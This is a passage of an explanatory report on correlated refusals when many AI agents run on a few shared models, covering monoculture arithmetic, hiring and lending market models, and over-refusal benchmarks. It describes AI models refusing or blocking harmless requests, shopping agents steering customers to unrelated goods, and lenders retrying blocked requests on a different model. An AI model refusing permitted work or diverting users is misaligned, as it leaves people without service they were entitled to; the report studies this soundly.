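# Correlated refusals when many AI agents share a few underlying models

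## What correlated refusals are and how they could arise

Correlated refusals are refusals that coincide across decision-makers more often than they would if each decided independently. A decision-maker here is any firm, person or AI agent that can accept or refuse an applicant, a customer or a request. A simple example is a person who applies for a loan to ten AI agents, each working for a different lender and all running on the same model. If the agents also read the same application and apply the same criteria, the applicant can predict the other nine answers from the first, and has in effect been evaluated only once.

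An agent is a system built on a large AI model that takes actions or decisions for a person or firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists what separates an agent from a chatbot: the user sets a goal and the system picks the means, it can call on tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly, for instance by making a payment. The paper also describes the supply chain behind an agent. A developer trains the model, and deployers adapt it for particular uses, often several of them in sequence or in parallel. A user, such as a bank, uses the resulting system, and a recipient is affected by the outcome without having had any part in producing it. Ten banks could end up on one model without ever agreeing to, because they may buy from ten deployers who all built on the same foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that many companies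 adapt for different tasks. A loan applicant cannot see that the banks share a model, and the banks may not know it either.

Most of the formal work on the problem concerns older screening algorithms, which only score or sort applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines its terms for any decision-maker, including humans, so the definitions apply to agents unchanged. The rates measured for screening algorithms are much harder to apply to agents.

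### What counts as a refusal

The word "refusal" covers three different events, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

In a model refusal, the model itself replies that it will not help with a request, usually because of its safety training.

A provider block comes from a separate filter that the model company runs around the model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, passes both the prompt and the answer through a set of classification models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block on its Claude models can come before any output or partway through an answer.

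An adverse decision is a rejection an agent makes as part of the job its owner deployed it to do, such as denying a loan or screening out a job application. It does not result from a malfunction or a safety rule.

A microbiologist might apply for a loan to open a testing laboratory. A lending agent could reject the application because the credit history is thin, which is an adverse decision. Or a filter could block it because the business plan describes laboratory methods, since Anthropic warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its biology filter. That would be an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. If the lender's software treats an unprocessed application as a rejected one, the microbiologist gets the same letter in both cases.

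The lender's own logs may not help much. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a filter's block carries its own stop code, while a refusal by the model itself comes back as ordinary text. A firm that counts stop codes will therefore find the blocks but miss the model refusals, and adverse decisions will show up as completed work.

A firm can also get round a block more easily than an adverse decision. Anthropic notes that resending a blocked request to the same model usually brings another refusal, but a different Claude model can usually answer it, because the company sets safeguards for each model separately. A lender can therefore automate a retry with a different model after a block. It has no reason to do so after an adverse decision, because it wanted the agent to be able to make such decisions.

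### The arithmetic of being refused everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan originally used the term only for reliance on the exact same algorithm, and Bommasani and colleagues extended it to systems built in similar ways. In the opposite state, polyculture, decision-makers rely on different algorithms that err independently. Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker a person approaches refuses them, and the systemic exclusion rate is the share of people to whom this happens. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), systemic exclusion is the most prominent objection to monoculture.

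Some people will be refused ten times by chance alone, so a raw exclusion rate needs a comparison. The usual one is the independence baseline, which is the systemic exclusion rate we would expect if each decision-maker kept its refusal rate but decided independently. It is the product of the refusal rates, so three lenders that refuse 20%, 30% and 50% of applicants have a baseline of 3%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the observed rate as how often firms X, Y and Z all reject applicant A, and the baseline as how often X rejects B, Y rejects C and Z rejects D, where B, C and D are three applicants drawn at random.

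Suppose each of the ten lending agents refuses 30% of people. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given person is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten share one model and follow its decision, the chance is 30%. If they are split among three independent models, all three models must refuse the person, and the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

| Independent models behind the ten agents | Share of people whom all ten refuse |
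|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.0006% |

The number of agents affects the calculation only by limiting how many models there can be. An eleventh or a thousandth agent on a model already in use repeats a decision the applicant has already had, so the applicant gets a new chance only from a new model. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the hiring study, tells job seekers that more applications through identical pipelines will not produce new evaluations.

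Under monoculture, the average applicant is no more likely to be refused by any single lender. In every row of the table, a person can expect three refusals from ten applications, but the refusals are distributed differently across people. With ten independent models, nearly everyone gets a mixture of approvals and refusals, and fewer than 3% of people get no refusals. With one model, 70% of people are approved by all ten lenders and 30% are refused by all ten.

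The 2.7% figure applies only if the applicant reaches all three models, which real applicants may not. If a large market is split evenly among three models and an applicant approaches three agents at random, the applicant reaches all three models only 22% of the time, and the chance of three refusals rises to about 10%. Applying to more agents helps only until the applicant has reached every model.

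The assumption that agents sharing a model always reach the same verdict is an idealisation. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) present it as a stylised case in which every company uses the same deterministic system and the same hiring criteria. They acknowledge that in practice vendors customise their systems and clients weigh the output against other information. Small amounts of independent variation make a large difference. If each of the ten lenders independently approved a random one in ten of the people the shared model would refuse, the share of people refused by all ten would fall from 30% to about 10%. The 30% is best read as an upper limit for agents that share a model, and the true figure depends on how much independent variation each firm adds.

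A harder problem with the baseline is that a rate above it does not show that a shared model is the cause, because applicants differ. Suppose one applicant in five is so weak that any lender would refuse them with 90% probability, while the rest face a 15% chance of refusal. Each lender still refuses 30% of applicants overall. Yet all ten will refuse about 7% of people, more than ten thousand times the baseline, even though the lenders share nothing and judge each file separately. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about human hiring managers, who often agreed long before algorithms, either because their companies needed the same things or because they held the same biases. Some people should also expect refusal everywhere, such as someone who applies to work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. So when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report that applicants in deployed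 hiring systems were rejected everywhere more often than the baseline predicts, the excess shows that the rejections are correlated but not why.

The 2022 paper divides the observed rate by the baseline, so a value of 1 means independence. This ratio separates correlation from strictness, but it grows very fast with the number of decision-makers. If all the agents share one model with a 30% refusal rate, the ratio is 3.3 for two agents and about 51,000 for ten, even though 30% of people are shut out in both cases.

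### Common cause, spread and supply

Ten refusals can coincide in different ways, and the arithmetic above describes only one, a common cause. The agents share a model that gives the same verdict each time, and none of them needs to know that the others exist. A provider block is also a common cause when one filter covers all ten agents. So is a shared record (a score, file or list that several decision-makers consult about the same person), as long as it holds facts about the person and not the earlier refusals.

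Spread is different because one refusal becomes a reason for the next. A lender turns someone down, the refusal is recorded in a file or a message between agents, and the next lender's agent treats it as a bad sign, which on a Bayesian account can be a reasonable inference. The order of applications matters, and ten agents on ten quite different models could still all refuse the same person. Only spread is a cascade in the strict sense, because refusals with a common cause do not trigger each other, though writers on AI risk sometimes use "cascade" for any pile-up of refusals.

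One way to distinguish a common cause from spread is to ask what would happen if the first lender reversed its decision. If the refusals had a common cause, the other nine lenders would still refuse, because the model would return the same verdict. If the refusals spread from the first lender, the later ones would have less basis, and some might never have happened. An appeal to a single lender could therefore undo much of the damage from spread but very little of the damage from a common cause.

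In the supply route, the provider withdraws the model or bars a user from it, and every agent that depends on that access stops working, without any judgement of the applicant. Microsoft can suspend or end a customer's access to its Azure OpenAI service after severe or repeated abuse. Governments can also order a cut-off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered that two Anthropic models be cut off for everyone who was not a US national, then lifted the restriction a few weeks later, according to the French competition authority's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). The same opinion finds that agent developers depend most heavily on their supplier when they reach the model through an API, the remote connection that lets one company's software call another's.

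Whether a withdrawal excludes anyone depends on what firms do when their agent stops responding. If a lender sends the files to human staff, its decisions are delayed. If its system treats no answer as a refusal, it refuses everyone in the queue, and ten lenders with the same default would refuse all their applicants at once. When the provider bars one person instead of a firm, the loss may look more like ordinary exclusion, since that person can no longer use any agent that requires an account with the provider.

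### How few suppliers there are

This matters because most agents rely on a few companies' models instead of being divided roughly evenly among hundreds of independent ones. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026.

The 84% figure comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which calculates shares from monthly users of AI assistants, according to Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), so it probably leaves out a bank's lending agent that calls a model through an API. The figure is good evidence that a few companies supply most of the AI assistants people use, but only indirect evidence about the agents that decide on loans or jobs.

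The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 203 fintech companies and 149 traditional institutions, among other respondents. Of the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, so at least 33% must have used both OpenAI's and Google's. In addition, 63% ran internal workflows built on outside foundation models. Firms that use a provider's models do not necessarily let them make decisions about customers. While 52% of the firms were adopting agents and 54% were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, these figures do not show how many had put an agent in charge of credit decisions. Older machine learning was still the most widely adopted kind of AI in the sample.

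The market looks more diverse when one counts models rather than suppliers. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) describes the model market as highly oligopolistic and notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain. But it also counts 47 developers and 453 active text models in April 2026, and finds that companies keep a place among the best models for their price for only a few months at a time. If those 453 models judged people independently, a market split evenly among just ten of them would leave almost nobody refused by all ten. But models with different names or owners are not necessarily independent. Two models from one company may share much of their training, and rival companies may train on much of the same data. If rival models refuse the same people, the three models behind the 2.7% could behave more like one.

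## What market models predict when everyone uses the same algorithm

An independence baseline assumes that each decision-maker would refuse the same share of people with or without a shared model. This is often impossible for employers, because an employer with one vacancy hires one person, however many applicants its algorithm favours, and a person who takes one job leaves the others for someone else. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such markets, and most of them predict less exclusion than the ten-lender calculation does. An "algorithm" in these models is anything that scores or ranks people, so the results apply to an AI agent only to the extent that it does the same. The models mostly leave out agents that negotiate or learn from each other.

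### Two firms and one better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, ask whether a shared algorithm can make hiring worse even when it works as intended. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much, so each needs a ranking. A firm can make its own ranking, which is noisy but independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor's, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

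Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's ranking does so 60% of the time. Assume also that errors follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

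| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each gets 1.236. Each would have got 1.241 if both had kept their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

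The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average for the firm that hires first rises from 1.43 to 1.47, because its list is better. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, and its average falls from 1.05 to 1.00. With separate rankings, the second firm could still spot the best candidate if the first firm had missed them. If only one firm gave up the algorithm, it would recover only part of that loss. It would choose less well whenever it hired first, and when it hired second, its better-informed rival would more often have taken the best person already.

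The general proof raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a private ranking. A firm with a private ranking does worse against a rival that uses the algorithm than against one with its own private ranking. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used private rankings than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if both used private rankings.

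The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings put different candidates at the top, each ranking's top candidate must on average be better than its runner-up. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

The effect is small in the paper's examples and does not always occur. In one case with three candidates, sharing an algorithm reduces the firms' total value by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. A shared algorithm that is accurate enough leaves both firms better off.

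*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) finds that, for any number of firms, the best achievable total value is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses its own source of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The limit holds if no candidate has negative value and if each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The paper describes this as reassuring, although it still allows a loss of half the achievable value.

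Both papers measure the quality of the people hired. In the 2021 model, exactly two people get jobs whichever rankings the firms use, so a shared algorithm can change who goes without a job but not how many people do.

### Many firms and a common cutoff

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and fewer places than applicants, where applicants also have preferences about where they work. Each applicant has a true value, and firms see a score equal to that value plus random noise. Under monoculture all firms see the same score, and under polyculture the noise is independent for each firm.

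The model's outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model, all firms make offers to everyone who scores above the same cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best. The cutoff is the score at which accepted offers exactly fill the available places.

In these models, sharing an algorithm does not change how many people are shut out, because the number of places is fixed. Suppose ten firms have places for half the applicants, and the scores are pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the firms share one score, the cutoff is 50, and half the applicants are rejected by every firm. If the firms score independently and keep the cutoff at 50, all but about one applicant in a thousand will get an offer, far more than there are places for, so the cutoff has to rise to about 93. Each firm then rejects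 about 93% of applicants instead of 50%, and half the applicants still get no offer, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. An independence baseline would predict that only 0.1% are shut out, but it assumes a 50% refusal rate, which these firms could not keep once they stopped sharing a score.

Whether firms share an algorithm affects who gets the places. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so only their best score matters. In one of Peng and Garg's illustrations, a single noisy score puts the weaker applicant, Bob, above the stronger one, Alice, 25% of the time. As the number of independent scores grows, the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's falls towards zero. With enough firms, almost all the places go to the strongest applicants. Under monoculture, there is only one score, so its errors remain however many firms there are. These errors hurt the firms,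 as well as good applicants whom the score underrates, and benefit weaker applicants whom it overrates.

That result requires very large errors to be rare. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), by the same authors, also covers long-tailed noise, where very large errors are more common. The result then reverses, and as the number of firms grows, polyculture gives every applicant the same chance whatever their true value, because an applicant's best score mostly reflects one lucky error.

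Applicants who find a place are better off under monoculture. Anyone who clears the cutoff has an offer from every firm and can take their favourite, while under polyculture they might have only one offer. Monoculture therefore makes some good applicants more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get nothing.

Sending extra applications helps only under polyculture, so polyculture favours people who can send more. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions figures for 2021–22, when applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Their theorems assume that applicants' preferences are random, but the main patterns also held in simulations where applicants largely agreed on which firms were best.

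### The same number without a job

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (who co-authored the 2021 model) use this reasoning to respond to the concern about systemic exclusion. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the number of people without a job is the difference between them, whichever algorithms the firms use.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, they both use the same one of six possible rankings. C is not hired in the two rankings that put C last, so the probability that C is not hired is 2/6, or 1/3.

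If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C can miss out in two ways:

- Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Two of Firm 1's six rankings put A first, and three of Firm 2's six put B above C, which makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which makes another six pairs.

The total is 12 out of 36, which is again 1/3. By symmetry the same holds for A and B.

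The example also shows that a candidate refused by one firm can still be hired by another, even when the firms share a ranking. The second-ranked candidate loses the first job but gets the second, because the top candidate is no longer available.

With separate algorithms, people can miss out even though no algorithm ranks them last. Suppose two firms each hire one person. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B misses out despite coming second on both lists. If both algorithms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again. Hedden and Raghavan use this case to answer the worry that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. With a shared algorithm, a change in who comes last always changes who misses out.

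The worry still applies if a shared ranking never changes. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what data the algorithm uses, not a result of the model.

They make a similar argument about social groups, using 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. A group's members can all miss out without being at the bottom of any list, just as B did. Using 90 different algorithms is therefore not necessarily safer for the group, since all 90 don't have to be biased against it for every member to miss out.

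If nothing is known about the algorithms, any particular group of ten has the same chance of being the ten without jobs under monoculture as under polyculture, about one in 17 trillion. If every available algorithm is known to rank some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm does this, only polyculture could exclude a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither system is clearly more dangerous for groups.

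The argument holds for the complete exclusion of a group, but a group can do much worse than others without losing every place. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, show that this can happen even when every decision-maker ranks the groups evenly, because scores can be more closely correlated across decision-makers for one group than for another.

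Suppose two equally large colleges together have places for half of all applicants, who come from two groups of equal size. Every score is a random number from 0 to 100. Members of the first group get the same score at both colleges, perhaps because both rely on the same test, while members of the second get two independent scores. Both colleges end up with a cutoff of about 62. In the first group, 62% of people get no place, compared with 38% in the second (0.62 × 0.62), even though each college on its own treats the two groups identically. Castera and colleagues list algorithmic monoculture as one possible cause of such differences between groups, for instance when shared data are more informative about some groups than others.

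### When firms compete for the same people

All these results assume that firms fill their places. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies what happens if they do not. In its model, every firm sees the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the applicants. The firms simultaneously choose whom to interview, then make an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random, and the firms that are turned down cannot go back to the pool.

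In a simple example, two firms can each interview 20% of applicants. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anyone who would pass one firm's interview would also pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, whose average score is 0.9, then 18% of all applicants get a job. If the firms instead divide the top 40% between them, the average score is 0.8 and 32% get a job.

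Neither firm would want to abandon that division, because an applicant whom both firms interview is worth at most half a hire to each, while even the weakest applicant in the top 40% has a 0.6 chance of passing. But if every firm follows the ranking, 18% of applicants get jobs whether there are two firms or two hundred.

So a shared algorithm can leave more people without jobs if firms use it naively. To avoid this, a firm needs to know whom its competitors are interviewing. Baek and colleagues find that a firm might need hundreds of observations to infer this from its own hiring records, so they recommend that hiring platforms publish the information. They do not compare the shared algorithm with independent scoring, although firms with independent scores would presumably interview fewer of the same candidates.

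Hedden and Raghavan treat this congestion as a small caveat. How much it matters probably depends on how easily firms can try again. In an extension of the model, firms can interview more candidates until they reach a hiring target. Firms that all follow the same ranking can still reach it, but they need far more interviews than firms that spread out. An AI agent that can return to the pool within minutes might lose fewer hires than a company that recruits once a year.

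Agreement among agents may also fade as a market reacts to it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) models a freight market that runs through language models and whose prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. On the first day, the agents' choices coincide as much as simpler market models predict. Whether this agreement lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on the mix of language models behind the agents.

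### Fixed places and thresholds

The claim that monoculture excludes no more people than polyculture depends on the number of jobs being roughly fixed and each person normally taking only one. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and the firms fill every job, ten people miss out under either system.

If 90 lenders replace the employers and each refuses the lowest-scoring 10% of applicants, a shared score makes all 90 refuse the same ten people, as with the ten lending agents. With independent scores, practically everyone can get a loan.

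Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed threshold of this kind would also shut more people out of work under monoculture. They reply that the comparison assumes more jobs under polyculture, with 100 people working instead of 90. They see no reason to expect polyculture to lower unemployment without evidence that a variety of algorithms creates jobs. Their argument is convincing for jobs, apart from the congestion problem.

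They extend the argument to credit, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. If that is right, lenders with independent scores would have to raise their thresholds. For 90 lenders to make only 90 loans between them, each would have to refuse about 97.5% of applicants, and ten people would again miss out.

Economic models of banking instead let the number of borrowers vary. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that use independent, imperfect tests. As the number of banks grows, a larger share of applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls. Shaffer's *The Winner's Curse in Banking* describes the same problem from the banks' side. Rejected borrowers can apply elsewhere, so a poor risk has more chances to pass for a good one when there are more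 banks.

A shared score would take those extra chances away from people who would default, but also from people the score underrates. Credit therefore lies somewhere between the two cases. Lenders can expand or tighten lending, and a worse pool of borrowers gives them a reason to tighten.

*Fairness under Competition* (2025) separates these two kinds of borrower by looking only at those who would repay. In a model with two lenders, it compares the share of such borrowers in each group who get at least one offer. Suppose each lender approves 80% of them. If the lenders make the same mistakes, 80% get an offer, and if their mistakes are independent, 96% do. A group for which the mistakes coincide will therefore do worse, even if each lender approves both groups at the same rate. With fixed thresholds, nobody gains when a good borrower gets no offer, whereas in the college example the other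 group gained the places that the first group lost.

A fixed number of places does not protect people from being rejected everywhere if one person can take several places. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and the same is true of interviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Hedden and Raghavan count only jobs because they think an interview is usually worth little without the job.

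| What people apply for | Is the number fixed? | Can one person take several? | Does a shared algorithm shut out more people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, rented homes, college places | Roughly, in the short run | Usually not | No, if every place fills |
| Interviews | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Loans | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, unless lenders adjust their thresholds to lend a fixed total |
| Bank accounts, answers from an AI model | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if thresholds stay the same |

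The fixed-places argument is weakest for bank accounts and requests to AI models. A bank that accepts one customer does not normally have to turn away another, and a model that answers one request does not have to decline the next. Both apply a threshold for acceptable risk, so the independence baseline suits these cases better than it suits jobs.

Model refusals and provider blocks can also matter in markets with a fixed number of places. If every employer's agent declined to process CVs that mention work with dangerous pathogens, employers could still fill all their jobs, but the microbiologists who wrote those CVs would not get any of the jobs.

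## Tests of whether different models refuse the same requests

Whether every employer's agent would decline the microbiologist's CV depends on how often different models refuse the same requests. Researchers have mostly tested this by sending models single prompts rather than by observing agents at work. These tests measure model refusals and provider blocks, so they are at best indirect evidence about adverse decisions. Most of the studies also report only each model's refusal rate, which doesn't show how often several models refuse the same request.

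### Overlap between two models

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the refusals of seven models on a new test set of about 1,100 prompts that look harmful but are not. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude refused. For Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available Chinese models, more than 80% of refusals coincided with those of other models.

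The 67% is the shared refusals as a fraction of GPT-4.5's refusals, and the 77% is the same shared refusals as a fraction of Claude's. Claude therefore refused about 87% as many prompts as GPT-4.5 (0.67 ÷ 0.77).

An overlap of 77% means little without GPT-4.5's overall refusal rate, because a model that refused 77% of all prompts at random would produce the same figure. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half of the test prompts. If it refused exactly half, Claude refused about 44%, and two models refusing independently at those rates would both refuse 22% of the prompts. The share that both models actually refused would be about 34%, which is 1.5 times as high. If GPT-4.5 refused 60%, the ratio would fall to 1.3.

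Partial answers add some uncertainty because they count as non-compliance in the compliance rate. They made up less than 15% of replies from GPT models. If the overlap figures include only outright refusals, GPT-4.5's refusal rate could be as low as 35% and the ratio as high as 2.2. The two models probably agreed more often than they would by chance, but by much less than a reader might infer from the 77% figure.

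The ratio also depends on the choice of test prompts. Suppose GPT-4.5 refuses 500 of 1,000 test prompts, and a researcher adds 9,000 everyday requests that both models answer. The overlap stays at 77%, but GPT-4.5's refusal rate drops from 50% to 5%, and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 15. The same problem arose with loan applicants, because any lender would turn some of them down. A high ratio may show only that some requests seem dangerous enough that any model would refuse them.

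The plain overlap is more useful than the ratio to someone whose request has already been refused. Claude accepted about a third of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. A more lenient model would accept more of them, even if GPT-4.5 also refused most of the prompts that model refused. Suppose GPT-4.5 refused 50% of the prompts and the lenient model refused 20%, and GPT-4.5 also refused four-fifths of that 20%. The lenient model would still accept about two-thirds of what GPT-4.5 refused.

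### Refusal rates across test suites

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites. Its refusal rates set some limits on how many prompts all six models refuse, though neither these rates nor overlaps between pairs of models give the exact number. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model itself refused in eight groups of prompts, and shows provider blocks separately for Claude Opus 5.

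| Prompts | Opus 5, blocked | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (benign) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| PHTest (benign) | 3.3 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| EVOREFUSE (benign) | 10.1 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | 17.4 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 25.9 |
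| FalseReject (benign) | 13.0 | 15.7 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 15.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 |
| PHTest (controversial) | 12.4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3 | 80.8 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 94.9 | 82.1 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6 | 59.7 | 98.4 | 91.6 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 94.2 |

A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it a refusal. Jordan calls these verdicts unanimous because the two judges agreed about a single reply, not because the six models agreed on whether to refuse a prompt.

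If the six models refused independently, the share of FalseReject prompts that all six refused would be about 0.05%, counting Opus 5's blocks as refusals. If their refusals overlapped as much as possible, that share would be about 15%, the refusal rate of the most lenient model. The published rates are consistent with either case or anything in between. On the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, refusal rates are so high that at least two-thirds of the prompts must have been refused by all six models, though it may be right for every model to refuse such requests.

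The table gives weak evidence that over-refusals carry over from one company's models to another's. Among the benign suites, all six models refused FalseReject prompts most often and OR-Bench-Hard prompts second most often. Both suites contain prompts selected because earlier models refused them. For FalseReject, these earlier models came from Meta, Cohere and Mistral, which made none of the six models in the screen. Yet the six refused 15% to 45% of the FalseReject prompts, compared with less than 3% of the hand-written prompts in XSTest. The comparison is imperfect because the FalseReject prompts were also rewritten repeatedly to look more dangerous.

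*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Meta's Llama-3-8B, for example, refused a request for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

Models' refusal rates differ even more in biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target protein. In one set, the task was to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin.

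At most about 0.1% of those requests could have been refused by all 19 models, because the most lenient one refused hardly any. A biologist who could try every model would almost always get some kind of answer, but one whose employer has contracts only with two strict providers might not.

### Blocks by the provider's filter

Studies based only on a model's replies can miss many refusals. In the screen of 7,664 prompts, Anthropic's filter stopped 794 prompts to Opus 5, or 10.4%, and 517 of those came from suites labelled benign. Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals, so the filter accounted for half of the total, and for nearly three-quarters on OR-Bench-Hard.

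The other models had far fewer blocks. Jordan counted 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none before the answer for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 are both Anthropic models, but Haiku 4.5 wrote two and a half times as many refusals. Two agents that use models from the same company could therefore refuse different requests, for different reasons.

Owners of agents that share a filter cannot adjust it by rewording the agents' instructions. The 10.4% figure comes from prompts in suites designed to test refusals. Ordinary loan files contain much less that looks dangerous, so the figure is not an estimate of how many loan applications the filter would stop.

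### Refusals during agent tasks

Few studies have recorded refusals while agents were carrying out tasks, and the samples are small. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) gave eight shopping agents ten requests each for lawful merchandise connected with Chinese politics or LGBTQ topics. Four agents refused none of the requests, one refused one and three refused two each, so no request was refused by all eight.

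The agents also left customers without the goods by steering them towards unrelated merchandise, which happened on 20% to 60% of requests, depending on the agent. The two agents that did this most often, at 60%, never refused outright. Each agent received only ten requests, so the differences between agents could easily be chance.

Refusals were far more common in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one scenario, the model chose between two sets of rules for how many decisions it could make without human review. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, and 1% of the time when the certain option came first.

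Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the refusals to a safety filter that gave no reasons, so the provider probably blocked the calls. The refusals extended beyond questions about AI. Opus 5.5 refused a third of the calls in scenarios about human matters such as medicine, investment and farming, and up to a third in some tests that offered only a plain gamble or a fixed sum.

The order effect could make agents more or less alike. Two lenders using Opus 5.5 might get opposite results because one lists "approve" before "decline" and the other lists it after. But if both bought the same software with the same template, they would be affected in the same way. The earlier Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of nearly 36,000 calls in the same study, so an upgrade could introduce refusals at many firms at once.

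A single refusal can also end a longer task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of tasks would fail. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which agents had to use protein-design tools, and three of six leading models refused every task.

None of these studies measured whether agents from several providers refuse to do business with the same people or firms. The shopping agents could refuse to look for goods, but they never had to decide whether to deal with someone.

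### Why refusals might coincide

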